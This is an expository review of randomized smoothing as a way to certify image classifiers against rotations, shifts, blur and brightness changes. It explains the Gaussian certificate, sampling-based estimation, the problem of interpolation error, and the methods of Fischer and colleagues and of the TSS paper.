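# Randomized smoothing against geometric, semantic and Wasserstein transformations of inputs

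## What does a certificate against rotation, blur or brightness change promise?

Randomized smoothing is a method for building image classifiers whose answers come with a proof of stability. A program makes many randomly altered copies of an image, runs each through an ordinary neural network (the base classifier) and returns the most frequent answer. This whole procedure is called the smoothed classifier. If the most frequent answer wins by a large enough margin, a short mathematical argument shows that no change to the image below a certain size can alter the result. Researchers first developed this argument for small changes to pixel values, and from about 2020 they extended it to changes that affect the whole picture, such as rotation, shift, blur and brightness.

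Neural networks have been publicly known since about 2013 to be vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered so that the classifier gets them wrong even though they look the same to a person. Many defences stopped the attacks that existed at the time but failed against stronger ones. A certificate is meant to rule out such failures for one stated family of changes, because its proof covers every attack in that family, including those nobody has thought of.

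Three image datasets recur in this work. MNIST contains 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 contains 32-by-32-pixel colour images of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. ImageNet contains photographs, usually cropped to 224 by 224 pixels, with 1,000 possible labels.

### Attacks with only a few parameters

Write φ(x, α) for the picture that results from applying a transformation to the image x with transformation parameter α. For a rotation, α is an angle. For a shift it is a pair of numbers, for a Gaussian blur a width, and for a brightness change the amount b in φ(x, b) = x + b, added to every pixel value alike. Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *TSS*, state the threat model that most later work shares: the attacker may choose any α from a range S fixed in advance, say all angles from −30° to 30°, and may do nothing else. A certificate for the smoothed classifier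 g at the image x then says that

g(φ(x, α)) = g(x) for every α in S.

Such an attacker has far less freedom than one who can edit pixels, but can still make networks misclassify most images. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) combined rotations of up to 30° either way with shifts of up to about a tenth of the image size, which is 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 on their ImageNet pictures. They tried 775 combinations on each image (31 angles and five shifts along each axis) and counted the image as correct only if the network classified all of them correctly. Accuracy fell from 99% to 26% on MNIST, from 93% to 3% on CIFAR-10 and from 76% to 31% on ImageNet. The drop was not caused by parts of the image leaving the frame, because ImageNet accuracy under attack was even lower, at 15%, when a black border kept the whole image in view.

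An attacker needs little skill. Ten random tries per image reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to 20%, while an attack that followed the network's gradient, the standard method against pixel-level defences, reduced it only to 63%. The gradient attack got stuck because the angles that fool a network are scattered across the range, with safe angles in between. A test, unlike a proof, can therefore overstate robustness, because a weak attack misses angles that fool the network and even a fine grid leaves gaps in the continuous range of angles.

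Engstrom and colleagues also tried to recover the lost accuracy. Adding random rotations and shifts to the training data raised accuracy a great deal on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but by less than three points on ImageNet. Training on the worst of ten random transformations, and taking a majority vote over randomly transformed copies of each input, raised ImageNet accuracy under the grid attack to 56%. This majority vote is a smoothed classifier without a proof of robustness.

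Later networks are more stable, but small shifts can still change their answers. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, moved pictures by a single pixel, without searching for a harmful direction, and saw the top answer change for up to 30% of ImageNet images. The rate was nearer 5 to 14% when they moved a crop window instead of moving a small picture across a black background. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, let an attacker pick the worst one-pixel shift of the crop window, which changed the label for about 7% of images with DINOv2 and 15% with OpenCLIP, two models pretrained on very large image collections. Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, report that a vision transformer's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 82.0% to 70.9% when the attacker had a wider choice of whole-pixel shifts,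 in which pixels that leave one edge re-enter at the other.

The same is true of models that answer questions about pictures. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya, 2025) shifted images sideways by up to 16 pixels. At least one shift changed the answer for 19% of images with GPT-4o and 17% with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Rotating the images by 30° changed the answer for 15 to 16%, though orientation presumably matters for some of those questions. Both models are old, so the figures are weak evidence about the newest systems.

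### Why a ball of pixel changes is the wrong description

Most certificates in the literature cover a ball in pixel space. They guarantee that the prediction stays the same for every change δ whose ℓ2 norm ‖δ‖ is below some radius. This norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes over all pixel values. If pixel values are scaled to run from 0 to 1, a radius of 1.0 allows only small changes. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) calculate in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that an attacker limited to this radius could alter 100 pixels by 25 of the 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8.

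If an ImageNet-sized picture is black on the left half and white on the right, hardly anyone would notice the edge moving by one pixel. Yet the move flips a column of 224 pixels from black to white in all three colour channels, so 672 values change by 1 and the ℓ2 norm of the change is √672, about 26. In a picture of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, the same shift inverts every pixel, so the norm is even larger. Brightening a picture by adding 0.4 to all 150,528 values gives a norm of about 155. By comparison, the largest radius for which Cohen and colleagues list an ImageNet result is 3.0.

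Certifying a bigger ball would not help either, even if it were possible. An ordinary photograph, whose pixel values spread by about 0.25 around their mean, lies only about 97 units from a blank grey square. A ball of radius 155 around the photograph therefore contains the grey square, and no sensible classifier should give both the same label. A ball large enough to include the harmless changes also includes meaningless pictures, whereas the range S of parameters describes the harmless changes directly.

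Experiments are consistent with the geometry. Engstrom and colleagues found that training against pixel-level attacks lowered accuracy under rotation and shift from 26% to 1% on MNIST and raised it from 3% to 6% on CIFAR-10.

### The Gaussian theorem

Pixel noise is nevertheless the place to start, because the certificates for transformations reuse its proof. Let f be the base classifier, and let ε be Gaussian noise: an independent random number for every pixel value, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to give to x + ε. Call the most probable class A. Let p_A be a lower bound on its probability and p_B an upper bound on the probability of every other class, with p_A at least as large as p_B. Cohen and colleagues proved that g(x + δ) = A for every change δ whose norm is smaller than the certified radius

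R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Its inverse Φ⁻¹ turns a probability back into z. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, and Φ⁻¹(p) grows without limit as p approaches 1.

The idea of the proof is easiest to see with two classes. Fix a change δ. The noisy copies of x form a cloud, the noisy copies of x + δ form the same cloud moved along by δ, and the two overlap. All we know about f is that it answers A on at least a share p_A of the first cloud. We want to be sure that it answers A on more than half of the second. So consider every conceivable classifier that fits what we know, and pick the one that does worst on the second cloud. An argument like the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result of 1933 about the most powerful statistical test, identifies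 it. The worst classifier answers A exactly where points are relatively most typical of the first cloud, and for two Gaussian clouds of equal width that region is everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. Its probability of answering A on the second cloud is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ),

which exceeds one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is below σΦ⁻¹(p_A). The real network cannot do worse than the worst case, so the guarantee holds for it too. With p_B = 1 − p_A the general formula reduces to this one, because Φ⁻¹(1 − p) = −Φ⁻¹(p).

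If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, then Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.326 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.326, so R = 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16. The worst-case probability of A falls as the norm of the change grows, from 0.91 at norm 0.5 to 0.63 at norm 1.0 and one half at about 1.16.

The theorem holds for any base classifier f, whatever its architecture, size or training, which is why smoothing reached ImageNet when proofs that trace bounds through a network layer by layer could not. The radius is also the largest that can be proved from p_A and p_B alone. For any longer change, Cohen and colleagues construct a base classifier with the same p_A and p_B whose smoothed answer flips. A larger radius at the same noise level therefore requires either a higher p_A or more information about f.

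A network trained only on clean photographs does badly on heavily noisy ones, so Cohen and colleagues raised p_A by training the base classifier on noisy images. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) still gives poor performance under noise as the main reason why smoothed classifiers disappoint. Increasing σ enlarges the radius but also obscures the image. On ImageNet in 2019, noise of 0.25 gave 67% accuracy on clean images and a guarantee at radius 0.5 for 49%. Raising the noise to 1.0 reduced clean accuracy to 44% and gave a guarantee at radius 3.0 for 12%.

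The argument doesn't require the noisy numbers to be pixel values, so in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020) could add the noise to an angle or a shift instead.

### Estimating the vote

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a deep network. Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling, the Monte Carlo method. Their certification procedure runs in three steps:

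1. Draw a small batch of noisy copies, 100 in their experiments, and take the most frequent answer as the candidate class A.
2. Draw a much larger fresh batch, 100,000 copies, and count how many receive the answer A. From this count compute a lower confidence bound on the probability of A, one that exceeds the true probability with a chance of at most 0.1%. Use this bound as p_A and set p_B = 1 − p_A.
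3. If p_A is above one half, return A and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Otherwise abstain, that is, return no answer.

The second step uses a fresh batch because the winner may have been chosen partly by luck, and measuring its share on the same batch would inflate the estimate.

Estimating the vote share from a finite sample reduces the certified radius. Suppose that σ is 0.5 and that 99,000 of the 100,000 copies vote for A. The observed share is 0.99, but the confidence bound is about 0.989, so the radius is about 1.14 instead of the 1.16 that a true share of 0.99 would give. With the same observed share from only 100 copies, the bound drops to about 0.91 and the radius to about 0.67. Even if all n copies agree, the bound is only 0.001^(1/n), which for n = 100,000 limits the radius to roughly 3.8σ however stable the classifier is.

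Certification is also slow. Certifying one ImageNet image took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds on 2019 hardware. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes smoothing as the state of the art in certification because it scales to large networks, but lists the need for tens or hundreds of thousands of samples per input as an open difficulty. Predicting a class without certifying a radius is faster. With 100 copies it took 0.15 seconds, though the classifier abstained on 12% of ImageNet images. With 10,000 copies it abstained on 1%. An attacker can exploit abstention by altering an image until the vote is nearly even, so that the system abstains instead of giving the right answer. The theorem as stated does not rule this out, because it guarantees which class would win with unlimited samples, but not that the win will be clear.

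### Three kinds of accuracy

Papers in this field report three percentages for a classifier. Benign accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that it classifies correctly. Empirical robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under the attacks the researchers tried. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly with a proof that covers the whole stated range.

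For the same classifier, test images and range, certified accuracy cannot exceed empirical robust accuracy. If an image is certified, the classifier labels it correctly for every α in S. An attack must choose α from S, so it fails on that image. The certified images are therefore a subset of those the classifier labels correctly under attack, apart from rare cases where sampling error made the certificate too large. Accuracy under the worst possible attack lies between the two figures, and the gap between them measures how uncertain we are about it.

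The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack can be small or large, as Li and colleagues' results on 500 ImageNet images show. For brightness changes of up to 40% either way, certified accuracy was 70.0% and accuracy under their strongest attack was 70.4%. The two figures differ by only two images, so the true robust accuracy on this sample is known almost exactly. An undefended network fell from 74.4% accuracy on unmodified images to 18.4% under the same kind of attack. For Gaussian blur, certified accuracy was 51.6% and accuracy under attack was 52.6%, compared with 8.2% under attack for the undefended network.

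The results are different for rotations of up to 30°, where the smoothed classifier was barely more accurate than an undefended network under the attacks that Li and colleagues tried (37.8% versus 37.0%). Its advantage is that its certified accuracy of 30.4% is a lower bound, whereas a stronger attack might push the undefended network's accuracy below 37.0%. Whether that lower bound is worth the loss of benign accuracy depends on who is likely to attack.

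### What the guarantee leaves out

A certificate for rotations up to 30° does not cover a rotation of 31°. Nor does it cover a 10° rotation combined with a slight blur, unless the range S includes that combination. The formula for φ limits the certificate as much as the range does. A brightness certificate covers adding the same amount to every pixel, but real lamps and shadows seldom change brightness so evenly. *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (2026) reports lighting attacks that cut the accuracy of several CLIP-type models, which match images to text, by nearly 60%. A brightness certificate would help against such an attack only to the extent that the attack shifts all pixels equally.

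Sampling error can produce overstated certificates. At a failure rate of 0.1% per image, up to ten are expected in a test set of 10,000. The proof does not rule out a successful attack on those images, though none may exist. For most uses, this seems a minor concern compared with the choice of range.

A more serious limitation is that a certificate guarantees that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) points out that a classifier which gives every input the same class with probability 0.75 would be certified everywhere and be useless. An adversarial example can also receive a certificate if it lies deep enough inside the wrong class. Certified accuracy avoids this problem because researchers know the correct labels of their test images. A deployed system has no such labels, so a certificate on an incoming picture does not show that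 the predicted label is right or that nobody has tampered with the picture. Cullen and colleagues conclude that today's certificates may amount to "more security theater than actual security". That is a fair warning about how people interpret certificates, but it does not refute the theorem.

The promise also depends on which image the proof starts from. Fischer and colleagues distinguish a distributional certificate, which researchers compute on clean test images and expect to hold on average for new ones, from an individual certificate, which the system computes for the possibly attacked input it receives. With pixel noise, the same calculation works for both, because if the received image is within R of the original, the original is also within R of the received image, and the two get the same answer. Rotation lacks this symmetry because rotating an image back does not restore its original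 pixels.

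## Why does resampling the pixels break the guarantee for rotations, and how can the error be bounded?

A digital picture stores brightness only at the points of a grid. When a program rotates the picture, most points of the new grid fall between points of the old one, so the program estimates their values from nearby pixels. This resampling blurs the picture slightly each time. Two rotations in a row therefore produce different pixels from a single rotation through the combined angle. The difference is often too small to see, but the proof behind smoothing over angles assumes that the two results are identical.

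### Where the proof needs exact rotations

A transformation ψ is additive if applying it twice is the same as applying it once with the two parameters added, so that ψ_β(ψ_γ(x)) = ψ_{β+γ}(x). For example, brightening a picture by 0.1 and then by 0.2 is the same as brightening it once by 0.3, as long as no pixel reaches pure white. For an additive transformation, the smoothed classifier draws β from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ instead of adding noise to the pixels. Fischer and colleagues proved that the radius formula for pixel noise still holds, with σ and the certified radius r in the units of the parameter, such as degrees.

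The same proof works because an attacker who applies γ shifts the Gaussian distribution of random parameters by γ, just as a pixel change shifts the distribution of noisy copies. If σ is 30°, p_A is 0.9 and p_B is 0.1, the radius is 30 × 1.28, or about 38°.

The classifier receives ψ_γ(x) and applies a further transformation with parameter β. The proof depends on replacing the result, ψ_β(ψ_γ(x)), with ψ_{β+γ}(x), but the two are only approximately equal for rotations of pixel images.

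### Why two rotations of 15° are not one of 30°

Bilinear interpolation, a common way of resampling, takes a weighted average of the four pixels around a point. If the point lies a fraction a of the way from the left column to the right one and a fraction b of the way from the top row to the bottom one, its value is

(1 − a)(1 − b)p₁ + a(1 − b)p₂ + (1 − a)b p₃ + ab p₄,

where p₁ to p₄ are the values at top left, top right, bottom left and bottom right. With values of 0.8, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2, a = 0.25 and b = 0.5, the result is 0.6.

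Suppose a black picture has one white pixel, of value 1, at its centre, and we rotate the picture about that pixel. To find the new value of the pixel just to the right of the centre, the program turns that position back by the rotation angle and looks up the old picture there. For 30°, this point is 0.866 pixels to the side of the centre and 0.5 pixels above or below it. The white pixel has a weight of (1 − 0.866)(1 − 0.5) = 0.067 there, and the other three pixels around the point are black, so the new value is 0.067.

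For a 15° rotation, the right-hand pixel takes its value from a position 0.966 pixels to the side of the centre and 0.259 above or below it, which gives 0.0253. A second 15° rotation uses the same position in the already rotated picture, where the centre is still 1 and its four direct neighbours are 0.0253. The centre now contributes 0.0253, the right-hand pixel itself 0.0181, and the pixel above or below the centre 0.0002, while the diagonal pixel is black and adds nothing. The total is 0.044, about a third less than the 0.067 from a single 30° rotation.

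This example understates the problem because the white pixel sits at the pivot, where a rotation moves things least. Far from the pivot, a small rotation acts locally like a shift. Shifting a lone white pixel sideways by half a pixel twice turns it into three grey pixels with values 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, while a single shift by one whole pixel leaves it white. The two results differ by 0.61 in ℓ2 norm, even though only one pixel was white to begin with.

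Write T_γ(x) for the picture after rotation by γ and resampling. Fischer and colleagues define the interpolation error as

ε(β, γ, x) = T_β(T_γ(x)) − T_{β+γ}(x),

where γ is the attacker's angle and β the random angle that the classifier adds. Their estimates of this error also include the rounding of pixel values to 8 bits. Li and colleagues illustrate the effect with a photograph: the version rotated twice by 15° looks very similar to the version rotated once by 30°, but is not identical.

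### What happens if the error is ignored

Fischer and colleagues' BaseSPT (SPT stands for smoothing over parameterized transformations) applies the theorem to rotations and ignores ε. They present it as a heuristic defence. To test it, they drew 100 random rotations of up to 30° for each image and kept the one with the highest loss. Without any special training, smoothing raised accuracy under this attack from 26% to 85% on CIFAR-10 and from 56% to 76% on ImageNet. For shifts of up to 4 pixels on MNIST, accuracy rose from 3% to only 53%. These gains may be optimistic, because the researchers scored the smoothed and unsmoothed classifiers on the same attacked images and did not search for angles that fool the smoothed one.

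They then tested whether the theorem's radius still holds for rotations. For 30 images from each of several datasets, they computed r as if rotations were additive, drew random rotations within that radius and checked whether the smoothed classifier changed its answer. On CIFAR-10, it changed for 14 of the 30 images. Shifts by fractions of a pixel also produced 14 violations in 30. For rotation, the answer changed for one ImageNet image, one image from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, and no MNIST images. The 14 violations prove that the radius is not a certificate. Finding none on MNIST is only weak evidence that the radius is right there, because the test used random draws.

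A rotation pushes the corners of an image out of the frame and brings in black triangles, and a later rotation cannot restore the lost corners. To test whether this caused the CIFAR-10 failures, Fischer and colleagues retrained the networks with a circular mask that blackens everything outside the central disc. They still found violations on 10 of 30 CIFAR-10 images. They then used their knowledge of the attacker's angle to replace the two successive rotations of the same masked images with a single rotation by β + γ, and all the violations disappeared. With the corners masked, therefore, the second resampling broke the guarantee.

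### Absorbing the error with pixel noise

The repair combines two smoothed classifiers. One uses pixel noise, whose certificate covers every small change to pixel values whatever its cause, including interpolation error. The other uses random angles. The construction goes as follows:

1. Find a number E that the norm of the interpolation error ‖ε(β, γ, x)‖ does not exceed.
2. Build an inner classifier by smoothing the base classifier with pixel noise of standard deviation σ_δ. Accept its answer only if its certified radius in pixel space is at least E, and count anything else as a wrong answer.
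3. For each random angle β, compare the picture rotated twice, T_β(T_γ(x)), with the picture rotated once, T_{β+γ}(x). They differ by at most E, so an inner classifier with a certified radius of E gives both the same answer.
4. Build an outer classifier that draws many random angles, asks the inner classifier about each rotated copy and returns the most frequent answer. As far as the inner classifier's answers are concerned, rotations now add up exactly, so the theorem applies and yields a radius in degrees.

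The inner certificate must reach E for almost every rotated copy, which is demanding. Under the two-class form of the Gaussian theorem, this means σ_δΦ⁻¹(p) ≥ E, where p is the probability that the base classifier returns the winning class under pixel noise. For E = 0.55 and σ_δ = 0.3, p must be at least Φ(0.55/0.3) = Φ(1.83) ≈ 0.967.

The system also needs enough samples to prove that p is this high. In the first version of their paper, Fischer and colleagues used these values of E and σ_δ for MNIST, with 200 noisy copies of each rotated image and a failure chance of 0.2%. If all 200 copies get the same label, the lower confidence bound on p is about 0.969, which is just enough. If one copy gets a different label, the bound falls to about 0.959, and the rotated image counts as a failure.

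The last complication is that nobody can easily prove a tight E that holds for every random angle. Fischer and colleagues settle for one that holds with high probability. Let ρ be the probability that something goes wrong for a random angle, either because the interpolation error exceeds E or because sampling error made the inner certificate too large. In the worst case, every such failure adds a false vote for class A. They therefore subtract ρ from p_A and add it to p_B:

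r = (σ_γ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A − ρ) − Φ⁻¹(p_B + ρ)),

where σ_γ is the standard deviation of the random angles. The correction is small when ρ is small. On MNIST the researchers used σ_γ = 30° and 200 rotated copies per image. If all 200 receive the same answer, the confidence bound on p_A is about 0.973. Subtracting a ρ of 0.001 leaves 0.972, which gives a radius of 57.2°. This is also the median radius in their results, so for at least half of the certified images the number of samples limited the radius, and not the classifier.

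Nesting one vote inside another multiplies the number of times the base classifier must run. With 200 rotated copies and 10,000 noisy versions of each, one MNIST digit needs two million evaluations, which took about 22 seconds. The most thorough CIFAR-10 setting needed three million evaluations and almost six minutes per image. The ImageNet experiments used only 50 rotated copies and 2,500 noisy versions of each, and certification took about 100 seconds.

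### Estimating the bound from data

DistSPT, the second of their methods, estimates E from example images. For an image x and a random angle β, the program must bound the largest error that any attack angle γ in the allowed range can cause. It cannot try every angle, so it uses interval analysis, which is arithmetic on ranges instead of single numbers. For example, if one quantity lies between 1 and 2 and another between 3 and 5, their sum lies between 4 and 7. The program takes a range of attack angles, computes a lower and an upper bound for every pixel, and derives an upper limit on the error. This limit is always valid but often too high. Splitting the range of angles into smaller ones and analysing each separately lowers it.

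Fischer and colleagues ran this calculation on 1,000 training images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. For rotations of up to 30°, the largest errors were 0.36 on MNIST and 0.51 on CIFAR-10, and on ImageNet the largest was 0.91. In the corrected version of their results, they set E higher, at 0.45 for MNIST, 0.55 for CIFAR-10 and between 0.95 and 1.35 for ImageNet. The errors are this small only because the system masks and slightly blurs every image before classifying it, which removes some detail. Without either step, the largest error on ImageNet was about 76.

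The program then checks E on a fresh sample of images. For each image, it draws thousands of random angles and counts how often the error stays within E. From these counts it computes a lower confidence bound on q_E, the share of all images from this source for which E holds at nearly every random angle. In the first version, the researchers showed with 99.9% confidence that q_E was at least 0.99.

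A reviewer of Fischer and colleagues' 2020 conference paper pointed out that such a guarantee has to hold over an entire, unknown data distribution, which seemed laborious to compute. Sampling addresses this concern for new images from the same source as the sample. It gives no assurance for images from another source, such as a camera that produces sharper edges, because sharp edges cause larger interpolation errors.

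The interval calculation was too slow for ImageNet's many large images, so the researchers replaced the maximum over all attack angles with the maximum over ten random ones. The two methods gave similar values where they could be compared, but a worse angle could lie between the ten sampled. The certificates for ImageNet and its ten-class subset, Restricted ImageNet, therefore formally cover only an attacker who picks the angle at random, which is a considerably weaker guarantee.

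A variant of DistSPT estimates a separate E for each test image. Most images have a much smaller error than the worst ones, so the inner classifier can work with less pixel noise. For this variant, Fischer and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 network with noise of 0.12 instead of 0.25. The base classifier's accuracy was then up to 76%, compared with 56% at the higher noise level. However, the variant requires the clean image.

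### Distributional and individual certificates

Whether a method needs a clean image determines which of these two certificates it can give. Suppose a laboratory proves, for 600 of 1,000 clean test photographs, that no rotation of up to 30° would change the classifier's correct prediction. It can then expect about 60% of new photographs from the same source to be equally safe, but an operator cannot use this distributional certificate to determine whether a particular incoming photograph is safe.

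The system must compute an individual certificate from the received image x′ alone, which may be a rotated version of an original x that it doesn't have. DistSPT cannot provide this certificate if it uses a separate E for each test image, because computing that E requires x. If E is estimated from training data, the system can certify incoming images, but only by assuming that E holds for x, which it cannot check from x′.

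### How much DistSPT certifies

In the corrected results for rotations of up to 30°, DistSPT certifies 85% of test images on MNIST, 19 to 25% on CIFAR-10, 50 to 61% on Restricted ImageNet and 6 to 12% on the full ImageNet. The ranges come from different settings, such as the number of rotated copies and the value of E.

When Fischer and colleagues raised E from 0.95 to 1.35 on ImageNet, the share of images that received a correct and certified answer at any radius fell from 30% to 16%. The number of classes also matters. Restricted ImageNet has the same kind of photographs and the same interpolation errors, but the base classifier reaches 78% accuracy on its ten classes and only 38% on ImageNet's thousand. Fischer and colleagues conclude that the quality of the base classifier under pixel noise limits the method more than image size does.

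These figures replace earlier ones because Maurice Weber and Linyi Li, two of the researchers behind *TSS*, found a bug in the implementation, which Fischer and colleagues acknowledge in the corrected version of 2021. The first version gave certified answers at some radius for 54 to 56% of CIFAR-10 images, and the corrected version does so for 31 to 32%. The networks and sample sizes also changed, which may explain some of the drop. The first version's abstract also gives a figure of 73% on Restricted ImageNet for rotations of up to 30°, but a quarter of the radii behind it were about 12° or smaller, so far fewer than 73% of the images had a certificate for the full range.

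On small images, methods that trace bounds through the network layer by layer competed well with smoothing. One of them, DeepG (2019), certified 87% of MNIST images for rotations of up to 30°, and 97% with more computing time, compared with 85% for DistSPT. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues list DeepG as better for rotations of up to 10° (62.5% against 37%) and DistSPT as better for rotations of up to 30° (22% against 10.6%). DeepG could not handle networks of the size used for ImageNet. DistSPT's main achievement was therefore to work on large networks, although there it gave only the weaker guarantee against random angles.

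### Reconstructing the possible originals

IndivSPT, the third method, computes E from the received picture x′, without using the original x or the attacker's angle γ. It assumes that x′ is a rotation of some original by an angle in the allowed range, but assumes nothing about where that original came from. It works out every original that could have produced x′, then finds the largest interpolation error that any of them could cause.

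The reconstruction proceeds pixel by pixel:

1. Take a pixel of the received picture and turn its position back by every angle in the allowed range. The result is a short arc in the original picture, and the program encloses it in a small rectangle.
2. Find the original pixels around this rectangle. The received value is a weighted average of four of them. Solve the bilinear formula for one of the four and let each of the other three take any value from 0 to 1. This gives a lower and an upper limit for the chosen pixel.
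3. If the rectangle overlaps several grid squares, keep every value that any of the squares allows. Then combine the limits from all the received pixels that could depend on this original pixel, and keep only the values that are consistent with every one of them.
4. Repeat the calculation with the new limits in place of the range from 0 to 1. Fischer and colleagues do this ten times, although the first few rounds bring most of the gain.

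One example uses a rotated digit and an attack angle between 23° and 26°. One bright pixel in the received picture may have drawn only a little over a third of its value from a certain pixel of the original. Even if the other three pixels were pure white, they could not account for the rest of the brightness, so the original pixel must have had a value of at least 0.72. The calculation also gives an upper limit of 2.48, which is useless because no pixel can exceed 1. Other received pixels raise the lower limit slightly, and the final range is 0.73 to 1.

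The program splits the allowed angles into thin slices and reconstructs a set of possible originals for each. In many slices, the limits on some pixel's value contradict each other, so no original could have produced the received picture at those angles. The program discards these slices, which saves time.

Fischer and colleagues tested IndivSPT on 1,000 MNIST digits rotated by up to 10°, with angles chosen to be bad for the base classifier. The smoothed classifier was correct on 82% of the attacked images. For 81%, IndivSPT could certify that the attacked image received the same answer as its unseen original. Computing the error bound took about a quarter of a second per image, and the smoothing took 25 seconds. For shifts of up to one pixel, tested on 100 images, the classifier was correct on 75% of attacked images and IndivSPT certified 59%. Computing the error bound took longer for shifts,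 at 14 seconds, because IndivSPT could rule out fewer possible originals.

The method fails on ImageNet because the reconstruction leaves patterns of pixels whose values it cannot narrow down. These raise E to about 40, while Fischer and colleagues consider at most 2 manageable. Even a base classifier that gives the winning answer 99% of the time would need pixel noise with a standard deviation of about 17 to absorb an error of 40. Pixel values run only from 0 to 1, so this noise would hide the picture completely. Yet people can easily recognise the reconstructed images, so the failure seems to come from crude limits on individual pixels rather than a loss of information. Tighter limits might make the method work.

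### Other kinds of interpolation

All these results are for bilinear interpolation. Bicubic interpolation, which fits smooth curves through sixteen neighbouring pixels instead of averaging four, produces larger errors between composed rotations. For the bound to hold on 99% of images, Fischer and colleagues needed an E of 1.10 on CIFAR-10 and 2.50 on ImageNet. At the smaller values their inner classifiers could handle, 0.55 and 1.20, it held on only about 27% and 28% of images. The change hardly affected MNIST, where they certified 90 of 100 digits at 30° with bicubic interpolation and 91 with bilinear. Each certificate applies only to one resampling formula, so a proof for bilinear rotation does not cover an attacker whose software uses bicubic.

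*TSS* avoids composed rotations by using pixel noise alone and covering the range of angles with closely spaced samples. Li and colleagues certify 63.6% of CIFAR-10 images for rotations of up to 30°, almost three times the share they list for DistSPT. The literature still treats the earlier work by Fischer and colleagues as a starting point. For example, *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) cites it for extending smoothing to geometric transformations.

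## Can a whole range of angles or scales be certified by covering it with samples?

In *TSS*, Li and colleagues handle rotation and scaling with TSS-DR, which classifies an incoming picture by ordinary pixel smoothing. It adds noise to the pixels but never rotates the picture, so it avoids the double resampling that breaks the guarantee for random angles. Rotation is used only in training and certification. To certify a clean image, a program rotates it to many closely spaced angles, computes a certified radius in pixel space for each rotated copy, and checks that the image at every angle in between lies within the radius of some copy.

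As an image rotates through a range of angles, it traces a curve in the space of all possible images. Each pixel certificate covers a ball centred on one point of this curve. If the balls cover the whole curve and all have the same label, no rotation in the range can change that label.

### Linking neighbouring angles by pixel noise

A transformation is resolvable if applying it twice equals applying it once with some other parameter that does not depend on the image. Adding a pattern to the pixels is one example, because adding two patterns in turn is the same as adding their sum once. Li and colleagues call a transformation φ differentially resolvable if some resolvable transformation ψ links any two of its outputs:

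φ(x, α) = ψ(φ(x, β), δ).

Here δ may depend on the image x as well as on α and β. For rotation, ψ adds δ to the pixels, and δ is the difference between the two rotated copies, φ(x, α) − φ(x, β). Any transformation fits the definition this way, but the method is useful only if nearby parameters produce nearly identical pictures and a program can prove how close they are.

Corollary 2 of *TSS* turns this into a certificate. Choose angles α₁ to α_N in the range S, and suppose that the smoothed classifier gives the same class A to all N rotated copies. Let p_A⁽ⁱ⁾ and p_B⁽ⁱ⁾ be the bounds p_A and p_B for copy i under pixel noise. The smallest certified radius among the copies is

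R = (σ/2) minᵢ (Φ⁻¹(p_A⁽ⁱ⁾) − Φ⁻¹(p_B⁽ⁱ⁾)).

The interpolation error, as TSS-DR defines it, is

M_S = max over α in S of minᵢ ‖φ(x, α) − φ(x, αᵢ)‖.

M_S is the largest distance from a picture rotated by an angle in S to its nearest copy. If M_S is smaller than R, the smoothed classifier returns A for every angle in S. This is because, for any α the attacker picks, some copy lies within M_S of the attacked picture. That copy's certified radius is at least R, so the Gaussian theorem guarantees the same answer for both.

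M_S measures the difference between two pictures that each come from a single rotation of the original, so a finer grid can make it arbitrarily small. Fischer and colleagues had to allow for a different error, between a picture rotated twice and one rotated once, which finer sampling does not reduce.

### Bounding the error between grid points

M_S is a maximum over infinitely many angles, so a program cannot measure it directly. Li and colleagues bound it from above in three steps:

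1. Divide the range with N equally spaced angles. The classifier must later certify a rotated copy at each of them.
2. Place n equally spaced angles in each gap, counting its two ends. Rotate the image to each of these inner angles and measure its squared distance from the copies at the two ends of the gap.
3. Limit what can happen between neighbouring inner angles with a Lipschitz constant L, which is a cap on how fast the squared distance can change as the angle changes.

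Write gᵢ(α) for the squared distance between the image rotated by α and copy i. If c and c + h are neighbouring inner angles in the gap between copies i and i + 1, then every angle between them has a squared distance to the nearer copy of at most

½ min{gᵢ(c) + gᵢ(c + h), gᵢ₊₁(c) + gᵢ₊₁(c + h)} + L·h.

The program takes the largest of these values over the whole range. Its square root is a proven upper bound on M_S.

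Using two levels greatly reduces the computation. Each inner angle takes one rotation and a subtraction, while each certified copy can take 10,000 runs of the network. A single level would need about N × n certified copies for equally fine coverage. The error bound also doesn't depend on the network, so a laboratory can compute it once for its test images and reuse it for every model.

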